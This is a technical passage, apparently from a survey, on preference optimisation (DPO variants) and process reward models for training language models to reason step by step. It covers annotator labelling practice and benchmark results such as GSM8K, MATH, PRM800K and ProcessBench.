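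L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the length of the chosen trace in tokens and α is 1. The extra term is the SFT loss, averaged over the trace. If trace A has 20 tokens, the term is 0.25 higher when its log-probability falls by 3 than when it rises by 2, so the two cases above no longer tie.

Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. For each training problem, they sampled 30 traces from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired traces that reached the right answer with traces that didn't. They added the human-written solution to the correct traces in case none of the model's were correct. After training, they could sample new traces from the trained model and repeat the process.

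| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen traces | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |
| DPO with the SFT term, four rounds | 81.6% |

DPO alone did worse than SFT alone, which did much worse than the two together. The log-probabilities suggest that this is because only the combination made the chosen traces more likely and the rejected traces less likely. Plain DPO made the chosen traces less likely. SFT on the chosen traces made the rejected traces more likely too, presumably because the two kinds of trace share so much text. Doing SFT first and DPO afterwards didn't help (60.3%), so the SFT term has to be there during DPO. These results are for a 2023 model on problems that are easy for current models, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

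Pang and colleagues checked only final answers, so trace B could have been among their chosen traces. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) wrongly describes their method as penalising incorrect intermediate steps.

Filtering the preference pairs can also work better than adding an SFT term. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but Razin and colleagues raised the rate further by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The choice of pairs is therefore at least as important as the choice of loss.

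### Four ways to make pairs from human data

People can contribute to a pair by writing one or both traces, editing one, or choosing between two that a model wrote. In each case the traces will differ in ways unrelated to sound reasoning, and DPO will use any difference that lowers the loss.

| Pair | Example for the tile problem | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human trace over model trace | "16/64 = 1/4, so 50" over trace C | Length, vocabulary, skipped steps |
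| Corrected trace over original | Trace B with a repaired second line over trace B | Whatever else the editor disliked |
| One human trace over another | A teacher's working over a pupil's | Fluency, confidence, education |
| Annotator's choice between model traces | Trace A over trace B | Length, layout, a good opening |

Pairs of a human trace and a model trace are easy to build, because any collection of human solutions can supply the chosen traces and the model can generate the rejected ones. But they also have the worst confound. If the model already solves half of the problems, sound reasoning distinguishes the chosen trace in only about half of the pairs, while human style distinguishes it in all of them. The easiest way to lower the loss is therefore to sound more like a person. Human solutions are also off-distribution, as the previous section explained, so the model initially gives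 the chosen traces very low probability.

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025), in *PORT*, come closest to testing how much the style matters. They used each step of the GSM8K solutions as the chosen text and made the rejected text in two ways. In the first, they kept the style the same and replaced the digits in the step at random, so that "16/64 = 1/4" might become "73/20 = 5/8". In the second, they had a weaker model write the step and then scrambled its digits, so that the rejected step was both wrong and in a different style.

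Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training. It reached 58.9% with scrambled human steps as the rejected text, but only 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B and 53.7% with steps from Gemma-2B. So the model improved most on arithmetic with pairs that differed only in their digits, and got slightly worse with one set that differed in style. You would expect this if style distracts from substance. However, on a science test the model scored about a point higher with the Llama-7B pairs than with the scrambled ones, and the gaps are small enough that some of this could be chance. Random digits also produce crude mistakes, such as 73/20 in the tile problem, that people don't make.

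A developer who has only human solutions can weaken the link between style and being chosen by having the model rewrite the human solution in its own words before pairing it. The developer can also include pairs in which a sound model trace is preferred to a faulty human one.

Corrections avoid most of the problem, because the two traces are the same apart from the edit. In the repaired version of trace B, only the second line changes. This works if the editor fixes mistakes and leaves everything else alone, which editors find difficult. If they also tidy the prose, the model learns to prefer tidy prose. Because the two traces are so similar, it would be sensible to use an SFT term and to watch whether the chosen traces become less likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a similar automated method that changes individual steps to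 find the one that caused a failure and then pairs the wrong step with a corrected one.

A pair of two human traces contrasts one person with another, rather than a human with a machine. Li and colleagues found that wrong think-aloud traces were much less coherent than right ones, so a model trained on such pairs might only learn to write coherently, which it probably does already. Two attempts by the same person at the same problem would make a cleaner pair, because the traces wouldn't come from different people. The model is also unlikely to write either human trace, so changing their relative probability may have little effect on what it does write.

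When an annotator chooses between two model traces, no human has to write a trace, but the reader's biases can affect the data. Lambert lists several known biases in such choices, including a preference for longer answers, a preference for certain kinds of formatting, and prefix bias, where the opening of a response has too much influence on the verdict. Prefix bias seems especially bad for reasoning. Traces A and B have the same opening, so someone who skims the first line and checks that the answer is 50 has no reason to prefer either.

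### When annotators disagree

That annotator will want to call it a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows ties and an eight-point scale that doesn't. Without a tie, people who see no difference in the reasoning have to choose on some other basis, which lets the confounds in the table affect their choice. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary choice before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

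Annotators often disagree even on ordinary requests. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement on reasoning should be higher where one answer is plainly wrong and the annotators check it. But agreement is a poor guide to quality for pairs like A and B, since two annotators who both overlook the cancelled 6s can still agree.

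Disagreement between annotators changes the margin that minimises the loss. If three of four annotators choose A, and all four choices go into the training data, the loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.75, which is a margin of 1.1. With a single annotator who chooses A, the loss treats the pair as if everyone prefers A. It then has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.40 at 0.7 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Mislabelled pairs make this worse, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the policy and the label disagree.

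It would probably be worth paying for several opinions on pairs where the difference is subtle, and for annotators to name the faulty line before they choose the better trace. Neither is cheap. Lambert's example of a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and he expects much of the early data to be thrown away.

### Comparing the model's own traces

Lambert also reports a widespread view that preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the traces come from the model being trained or a closely related one. This makes sense because DPO only changes the relative probability of the texts in the pairs, so it is most useful when the model might write those texts itself. For example, a pair that rejects "Cancel the 6s" helps correct a model that habitually cancels digits, but does little for a model that never makes that mistake.

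Rafailov and colleagues already assumed this in their original recipe, in which a developer samples both responses from the reference model and asks people to choose between them. For a developer who has only someone else's pairs, they suggest first running SFT on the chosen responses, so that the reference model is at least closer to the model that wrote them.

On-policy pairs go out of date as the model changes. Online DPO addresses this by sampling new pairs of responses during training and using a reward model to pick the better one. Pang and colleagues sampled new pairs in rounds, and their results suggest that fresh pairs matter. A second round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%. DPO on a fixed dataset also can't discover solutions that aren't already in it, and new pairs partly fix this.

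This is awkward for human data because people can't check fresh traces every day, as a program can. A written solution stays useful when the developer trains a new model, but a judgement about the old model's mistakes may not.

The evidence for on-policy pairs is also weaker than the consensus suggests. Lambert himself says that the need for them "is not well documented". Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is a counterexample, since the pairs that reduced the model's refusals were made of its own responses. Human-labelled pairs of responses from a variety of other models did not have this effect. A model's responses to a prompt are often very similar, and this similarity can matter more than whether the responses are its own.

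### Pairs that differ at one step

A pair can also compare single steps instead of whole traces. Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a flawed trace and keeps the correct steps before the first mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that the training then raises the probability of a correct next step and lowers that of the incorrect one, given those steps. The loss is the DPO loss, with the problem and the shared steps as the prompt and a single step in place of each trace.

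For the tile problem, the prompt would now include "The blue share is 16/64". The chosen text is "Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4" and the rejected text is "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4". Neither text includes the final answer, so the update no longer lowers the probability of the 50 at the end of trace B. The pair now identifies which line was wrong, which is the most important part of credit assignment here. The update still treats the whole rejected line as wrong, including the correct 1/4. It also ignores everything after the first mistake, so a second, unrelated mistake is not penalized.

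Someone has to find the first mistake and supply a better step. Lai and colleagues used stronger language models to tell good steps from bad ones. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, uses a process reward model to label each step by whether attempts continuing from it reach the right answer. This method would miss the mistake in trace B, because attempts that continue from "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4" will mostly reach the right answer, 50. A person who understands fractions would reject the step, and cases like this are the best reason to pay for human labels on steps. The model could then generate replacement steps until the person accepts one, which keeps human style out of the pair.

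*GPO* (2025) connects single-step pairs to reinforcement learning through a theorem. A step's advantage A is how much it raises the expected reward above the model's average from that point. The theorem assumes that both steps in every pair come from the reference model and that the step with the higher advantage is always preferred. Under these assumptions, DPO has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights the log-probability of each step by exp(A/β).

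Suppose the model has a 60% chance of reaching 50 after the first line of the tile problem, 90% after dividing by 16, and 5% after writing that 16/64 is 1/3. The advantages of the two steps are 0.3 and −0.55. With β at 0.1, their weights are about 20 and 0.004, so the model learns a lot from the good step and almost nothing from the bad one. But cancelling the 6s also leads to 50 about 90% of the time, so it gets the same weight of 20 as dividing. An annotator who rejects it is judging soundness rather than advantage. The theorem doesn't cover that judgment or steps that a person wrote.

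GPO, which concentrates training on critical steps, beat plain DPO on all seven scores in its comparison, by 1 to 7 points. The survey of mathematical reasoning credits Step-DPO with notable improvements on word problems. The two solutions in each of Lahlou and colleagues' pairs also shared a beginning, which was the earlier steps of the human solution. Step-Controlled DPO, another variant, has a model introduce an error at a chosen step, so nobody has to look for one.

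*CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first mistake in a trace may be accurate but explore too few of the possible ways to solve a problem. Its method adds advantage estimates to the DPO loss, so that pairs with a large difference in advantage count for more than pairs with a small one. This seems right for problems where the difficulty is in choosing a plan, because a trace can follow a hopeless plan for a page without containing a false statement.

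### Using step scores to rank whole traces

In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) paired whole traces and used step scores to decide which trace should win. To get the scores, they restarted the model from points in the middle of its traces, counted how often it reached the right answer, and trained a process reward model on the counts. They multiplied the scores along a trace to get its overall score. They then trained on the usual pairs, which prefer a trace with a right answer over one with a wrong answer, plus pairs of traces that both had right answers but whose scores were far enough apart.

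On LogiQA-v2, a test of logical reasoning, Llama-2-7B scored 45.5% with SFT, 53.1% with DPO on the usual pairs, and 55.5% with the extra pairs added. The extra pairs helped less in mathematics. They took Gemma-2B from 50.6% to 52.8% on GSM8K, but from 16.0% to 15.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeekMath-7B, a stronger model, barely changed on either.

Jiao and colleagues wanted the extra pairs to improve the reasoning and not just the answers, so they had GPT-4 compare traces on 261 questions that both versions of the model had answered correctly. GPT-4 rated the traces from the model trained on the extra pairs better overall in about 68% of cases. Some of this may reflect brevity, because the scores are products of probabilities, and a product shrinks with every additional step, which favours short traces. GPT-4 found that model's traces more concise in nearly 60% of cases.

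The method helps less with credit assignment than single-step pairs do. The step scores affect which trace is preferred, but the update still lowers the probability of every line in the rejected trace after the two diverge.

### How far apart the traces should be

If very similar traces make bad pairs, the size of the difference between the two traces may matter more than the quality of the chosen one. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as the "delta learning hypothesis". They found that a model could improve by training on pairs of responses from two weaker models, as long as one was better than the other.

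In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on reasoning. The student, Nemotron-8B, solves 91% of problems in the MATH benchmark. For one set of pairs, they chose traces by s1-7B, which solves 80%, over traces by s1-3B, which solves 61%, without checking any answers. The student was therefore better than both of its teachers. SFT on the s1-7B traces made the student worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on pairs with checked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

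This makes sense given how the update works. SFT copies everything in the chosen trace, including its flaws. In DPO, flaws that both traces share tend to cancel, leaving a push away from the mistakes s1-3B makes more often than s1-7B.

Lee and colleagues next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected traces and took the chosen traces from increasingly capable models. Scores on science and programming rose steadily, while scores on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed. A judge model also rated each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the last, which they call step coherence. The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected traces grew from 0.96 when the chosen traces came from s1-7B to 2.08 when they came from Nemotron-49B.

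Lee and colleagues sampled traces from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and built four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 problems, varying which answers were right. In one set, the preferred trace had a right answer and the rejected trace a wrong one. A second set reversed this. In the third both answers were right, and in the fourth both were wrong. Surprisingly, training on any of the four sets raised the mathematics score above the untrained model's 71.1%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones gave the highest score, 73.0%, and pairs of wrong answers gave the lowest, 71.9%.

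Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain why the model also improved on the set that prefers wrong answers to right ones. Traces with wrong answers presumably have worse reasoning on average, so those pairs should favor worse reasoning. Perhaps almost any DPO on tidy mathematical traces helps this model a little, whatever the labels. Differences between training runs could also account for part of the ranking, since the scores span 1.1 points.

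When traces by s1-32B were preferred over traces by s1-3B, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select on, but it is hard to separate from a sensible overall strategy because the top 1,000 pairs on the two measures overlapped by 87%. This suggests that a developer paying people to judge pairs could buy fewer judgements and focus on pairs where one trace's steps are clearly more coherent than the other's.

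The Allen Institute for AI used this idea to train a reasoning model in Olmo 3, an open family of models it released in November 2025. The model went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, the institute paired traces by Qwen3-32B with traces by Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the same family about fifty times smaller.

Models produced all of these traces and the quality ratings. If the same holds for people, a developer could get useful pairs from a competent student and a struggling one, without paying the $1,000 for an expert solution. But the struggling student would also be less fluent, and the model might learn only to write more fluently.

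## Process reward models trained on human step labels

Step-DPO builds each preference pair around the first mistake in a trace, which someone has to find. Developers can also label every step as correct or incorrect and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels. A PRM takes a problem and a trace and scores each step, even in traces that no person has seen.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used the school-level problems of GSM8K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used the harder MATH benchmark and released its step labels as PRM800K. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the studies' labelling rule, and many still train on PRM800K.

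### What the annotators did

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution. The annotator marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing that step. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Annotating 1,560 model solutions this way produced 9,856 step labels.

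Lightman and colleagues asked human labellers to label each step of a solution in turn. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also made progress towards the solution, and anything else was negative. "Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4" would be positive, while "16/64 means 16 divided by 64" would probably be neutral. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. For nearly all the data, labelling ended at the first negative step.

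Stopping at the first mistake makes sense because it saves time and avoids steps that are hard to label. Trace C gives 16/64 as 1/3 and the number of blue tiles as about 67. A third of 200 is about 67, so the last step is correct arithmetic on a false premise, and two careful annotators could label it differently. Stopping at the first mistake also simplified Lightman and colleagues' comparison with outcome labels, because the only extra information in the step labels was the position of that mistake.

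Both teams at first asked more of their annotators, then dropped the extra work. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers rated several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The traces often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, and this phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. Uesato and colleagues initially asked annotators to correct the faulty step, but had trouble explaining what a good correction was. Some annotators stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid route. Building preference pairs from corrected traces will probably involve the same difficulty.

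Both teams screened their annotators strictly and kept checking their work. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions each and accepted the 21 who found the first mistake in at least three. They had two people label a fifth of the training problems, then dropped four annotators who disagreed too often with the others, along with about a fifth of the data. Lightman and colleagues screened people with 30 questions, admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and continued to mix test questions into their work. They collected almost 1.1 million labels, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 traces after they removed test questions and unfinished work.

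Annotators find it much harder to judge traces like B. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first mistake in the training traces, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.915. For the final evaluation, they judged whether traces with right answers were correct throughout. They still agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34, because when most traces are sound, two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Some of the errors they found are also debatable. An annotator failed one of the five randomly chosen examples in the paper because of a blank line, and Uesato and colleagues say they would have passed it.

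Traces like B are probably also rare in the training data. Uesato and colleagues labelled only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and Lightman and colleagues mostly chose traces with wrong answers. This finds mistakes efficiently, but a program can already reject trace C by checking its answer. The labels also show where the mistake is, and the PRM then has to generalise from traces like C to traces like B.

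### From labels to scores

A PRM is usually a language model that predicts a label after each step, much as it would predict the next word. If y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and q_t is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, training lowers

L = − Σ [ y_t log q_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − q_t) ],

with the sum running over the labelled steps. In trace B, the first line has the label 1 and "Cancel the 6s" has the label 0. A PRM that gives them 0.98 and 0.10 has a loss of 0.13. If it gave the second line 0.90 instead, the loss would be 2.32. Under the PRM800K rule the last line of trace B has no label, so it adds nothing.

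To rank whole traces, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Here are some invented scores for traces A and B:

| Trace | First step | Second step | Answer | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

This PRM clearly prefers trace A, which an answer check can't do.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. The 0.60 for the answer in trace B is less meaningful, because the PRM's training labels stop at the first mistake. In Uesato and colleagues' data, each label records whether all the steps so far are correct, so the last score already covers the whole trace, and multiplying the scores would count the same possible mistake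 several times. A PRM that had learned those labels well wouldn't raise its score from 0.10 to 0.60.

Multiplying step scores favours short traces. Ten steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.74, which is lower than trace A's, even though each step scores higher than trace A's weakest. Using the lowest step score avoids this but ignores how small doubts add up. The choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues tried both methods, counting neutral steps first as correct and then as incorrect. The four versions solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of test problems.

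### Similar answers, fewer trace errors

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error in a 70-billion-parameter model. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of traces with right answers in which annotators found at least one incorrect step. In one such trace, the model calculated that someone uses six face masks a day. To get the number for two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer.

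For each problem, the model generated 96 traces. A reward model weighted the answers, then selected the best-scoring trace for the winning answer. Some versions of the model started with SFT on the human solutions in GSM8K, and others with only a prompt with five worked examples. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly sampled many attempts and trained on those with high rewards.

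| Training | Trace picked by | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| SFT | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| SFT, then RL with the PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompt, then RL with an ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |

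The final-answer errors are fairly close, so models could get right answers without step labels. Uesato and colleagues put more weight on trace error, which was 3.8% for their best process-based method and 12.4% for the best model trained by RL on final answers alone.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the ranges are wide, because the lower figure counts only errors that both raters saw and the upper figure counts errors that either saw. By the lower figure, the two models have error rates of 0.5% and 2.1%, or about one trace and four traces in samples of 200. Second, the models had different starting points. The 12.4% model started from a prompt, and the same RL after SFT on human solutions gave a trace error of 3.7%, so most of the gap seems to come from SFT on human solutions. Uesato and colleagues count that SFT as process-based training too, so the results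 support human reasoning as a source of sound steps but provide little evidence about step labels in particular.

The ORM also judged steps better than its training would suggest. Every step in its training traces got the label of the final answer, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Part of the explanation must be that an ORM can't tell from a correct first line that the trace will go wrong later, so "correct" is a sensible guess. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only for traces like B. They suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to check the steps than to work out the answer. This would also explain why RL with an ORM reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels. They warn that the same may not hold outside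 mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to lead to a result that people approve of.

### Choosing among 1,860 traces

Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with models fine-tuned from GPT-4. For each of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a fixed model generated 1,860 traces, each reward model chose one, and a program checked its answer. The PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems and the ORM for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, without a reward model, gave 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of traces. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

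The two reward models had different training data, though. The ORM was trained on 100 random traces per problem, a set about ten times larger than PRM800K that shared no traces with it. Lightman and colleagues had chosen PRM800K's traces to be informative, so the 5.8-point gap combines the effect of step labels with the effect of choosing traces well.

A matched comparison using human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM instead. They trained small reward models on the same traces, each with one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's step labels up to the first mistake, its label for the whole trace, or a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-trace labels also worked better than final-answer checks, presumably because the PRM rejected some traces that reached the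 right answer through faulty reasoning.

This is good evidence that the position of a mistake is useful to a reward model, but weaker evidence about human labels, because a model's judgements may be more consistent than people's and easier for a smaller model to imitate.

Lightman and colleagues also used the simulated labeller to measure the value of active learning, which means choosing the examples that should teach the model most. During the main collection, they had shown human labellers "convincing wrong-answer" traces, which the current PRM rated highly even though the answer was wrong, so the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the simulation, a small PRM scored 1,000 traces per problem. Convincing wrong-answer traces made up 80% of the training data, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining traces. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient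 as choosing traces at random. The estimate comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the largest active-learning run fell slightly below its line. Retraining the small PRM between rounds, as the team had done with the human labellers, was unstable and brought no improvement.

The PRM's clear lead here seems to conflict with an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, which found little difference in final answers between process and outcome training. Lightman and colleagues think the reason is scale. In their simulation, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as the amounts grew. Their explanation is plausible because PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier study.

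The PRM still missed some mistakes. In a problem about swapping balls of five colours, it passed a step that gave five as the number of ways to return a ball of the same colour. The correct number was ten, because the person returning the ball had two of that colour to choose from.

Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on the PRM's scores, which would have been a harder test because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. A PRM is also less needed to pick answers on MATH now that small models such as Nemotron-8B solve most of the problems.

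### How PRMs do on newer tests

A PRM can choose a trace with the right answer without finding the mistakes in the others. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding directly, using 3,400 traces from twelve open models. The task is to identify the first incorrect step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on traces with errors and accuracy on traces without them, so a PRM that never reports an error scores zero.

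Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but these experts still hesitated over many of the olympiad problems and had to be given reference solutions. Three experts first labeled each trace, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the traces because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed traces they kept from the hardest of their four sources, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%. As models take on harder problems, reliable step labels will be difficult to get, however much annotators are paid.

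The labels also show that trace errors become common on hard problems. Among traces with right answers, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest source. The traces come from 2024 models, so current rates may be lower, but checking only the final answer clearly misses more errors on harder problems.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K that averaged 56.5, well above the other open PRMs in the comparison, such as Math-Shepherd (31.5), which learned from automatic labels. But GPT-4o, which was only prompted to find the mistake, scored 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

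PRMs have since improved. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. This model is the best PRM in the paper's comparison, but it still scores 12 points below o1-mini, a model from 2024, and current reasoning models presumably do better still. PRMs are often smaller and cheaper to run than general models, which matters if a developer has to score 1,860 traces per problem. A general reasoning model looks like the better choice for finding the mistake in a single trace.

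PRMs also tend to miss mistakes rather than flag correct steps. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown, the PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 86.1% of the error-free traces from Omni-MATH but found the first mistake in only 29.8% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 44.3. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,595 human-labelled traces in science and logic. The PRMs again tended to miss mistakes, while general language models flagged too many steps. Existing PRMs were much weaker on these subjects than on mathematics. Nearly all the open ones had been trained only on mathematics, and the kinds of mistakes also differ. In the logic problems, at least 80% of the labelled mistakes were invalid inferences, and hardly any were miscalculations.

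### When a trace repairs its own mistake

The first-error rule suited the models of 2022 and 2023, whose traces mostly went straight from the problem to an answer. Current reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and go back. Suppose trace C had continued: "16/64 is 1/3. But three 16s are only 48, so it's 1/4. A quarter of 200 is 50." Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, everything from "1/3" onwards counts as incorrect, including the correction. Under the PRM800K rule, the labeller stops at "1/3" and never sees the correction. If the PRM gives that step 0.05, the trace can't score above 0.05 by either the product or the minimum, even though the reasoning ends up sound.

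*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still applies the rule, counting every step after the first mistake as incorrect when it evaluates a PRM on ProcessBench.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a plain PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and used it to choose among traces by six models on MATH problems. It raised average accuracy from 64.4% for a single attempt to 69.1%. But for a Qwen3 model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 46.0%, so picking a trace at random would have been better. A reward model trained only on final answers raised the same model's accuracy to 62.4% and the average across all six to 73.9%. It therefore did better than the PRM, the reverse of what Lightman and colleagues found.

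Repairs are one likely cause, but the R1-style traces also differ from those in PRM800K in length and style. 51.6% is also low for a model of this kind, possibly because a length limit cut many of its traces short.

One response is to show the PRM the steps that follow the one it is judging. In Zhang and colleagues' own analysis, a PRM given only the trace so far located the first mistake incorrectly in 37.6% of cases. Including the later steps cut this to 15.7%, largely because the PRM no longer marked useful detours as errors. The drawback is that the PRM needs a finished trace, so judging a step while the policy is still writing requires generating the rest first.

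Gan and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to let a trace recover. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into a trace that was valid until then. The repair probability β is the chance that it fixes a trace that was already invalid. If p_t is the probability that the trace has no unresolved error after step t, then

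p_t = p_{t−1} · (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1}) · β_t,

starting from p_0 = 1. With invented probabilities, the longer version of trace C would go like this:

| Step | Break | Repair | Probability that the trace is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The blue share is 16/64" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| "16/64 is 1/3" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "But three 16s are only 48, so it's 1/4" | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "A quarter of 200 is 50" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

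The trace ends with a score of 0.88 because the score reflects whether an error remains uncorrected. A product of the step scores would stay low after a single low score, even if a later step corrected the error.

Repair probabilities are hard to learn from human labels because labellers who stop at the first mistake never mark a repair. For each trace with step labels, Gan and colleagues therefore added three with only an outcome label. If the answer is right, training raises the last p_t, and the formula passes this signal back to the earlier steps.

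Trace B shows the risk of this. Because its answer is right, training would push the PRM to treat "Cancel the 6s" as harmless or the next line as a repair, and neither is true. Gan and colleagues chose outcome data that another reward model had already filtered, which should remove some of these cases but probably not all.

Trained on the same fifth of PRM800K, their method scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for the plain PRM. Modelling repairs added only 1.3 points of this gain, since a version with the repair probability fixed at zero still scored 64.5. But ProcessBench only tests whether a model finds the first mistake, so recognising a repair earns no credit.

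Beam search is a fairer test because the policy extends several partial traces at once and the PRM's scores determine which ones to keep. A PRM that still penalizes a mistake after a later step repairs it will therefore discard good traces. Holding the repair probability at zero lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9%.

The trained PRM also behaves less like the table than its design suggests. The formula is equivalent to p_t = β_t + (1 − α_t − β_t) · p_{t−1}, and the median value of the factor in brackets was only 0.09, so at a typical step the new score hardly depends on whether the trace was valid before. The PRM seems to score most partial traces almost from scratch, which may work well but doesn't really track open errors.

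To test the repair scores, Gan and colleagues needed examples of steps that follow a mistake. Human-labelled examples were scarce, so they had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps. The scores were generally higher for steps that repaired the mistake than for steps that left it in place. Human annotators could supply better examples if they kept reading after the first mistake and marked the step, if any, that corrected it. This would cost more per trace, and annotators would need a clear rule for when a mistake counts as repaired.

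## Step labels produced without human annotators

Human step labels are slow to collect and go out of date as models change, so most later PRMs have been trained on software-generated labels. The usual method needs only a language model and problems with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics.

### Counting the continuations that succeed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. They estimate it like this:

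1. Cut the trace after the step.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, write N continuations.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the number of matches, k, into a label.

If k of N continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 when k is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is k/N. Both are Monte Carlo labels, meaning they are estimated from random samples.

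Suppose a completer writes eight continuations after the second step of each tile trace:

| Second step | Continuations that reach 50 | Hard label | Soft label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4" | 8 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| B: "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4" | 8 | 1 | 1 | Incorrect |
| C: "16/64 is 1/3" | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | Incorrect |

The invalid cancellation in trace B will score as high as the division in trace A, however many continuations the completer writes. In trace C, one continuation corrects the mistake, since three 16s are only 48, and this is enough to give the faulty step a hard label of 1. The soft label of 0.125 is at least low enough to suggest an error.

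Monte Carlo labels therefore measure whether a step is promising, whereas a human annotator judges whether it is valid. A valid step can also look unpromising on a hard problem, because the completer may fail even from a good start. If each of eight continuations has a 5% chance of success, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the valid step will get a hard label of 0.

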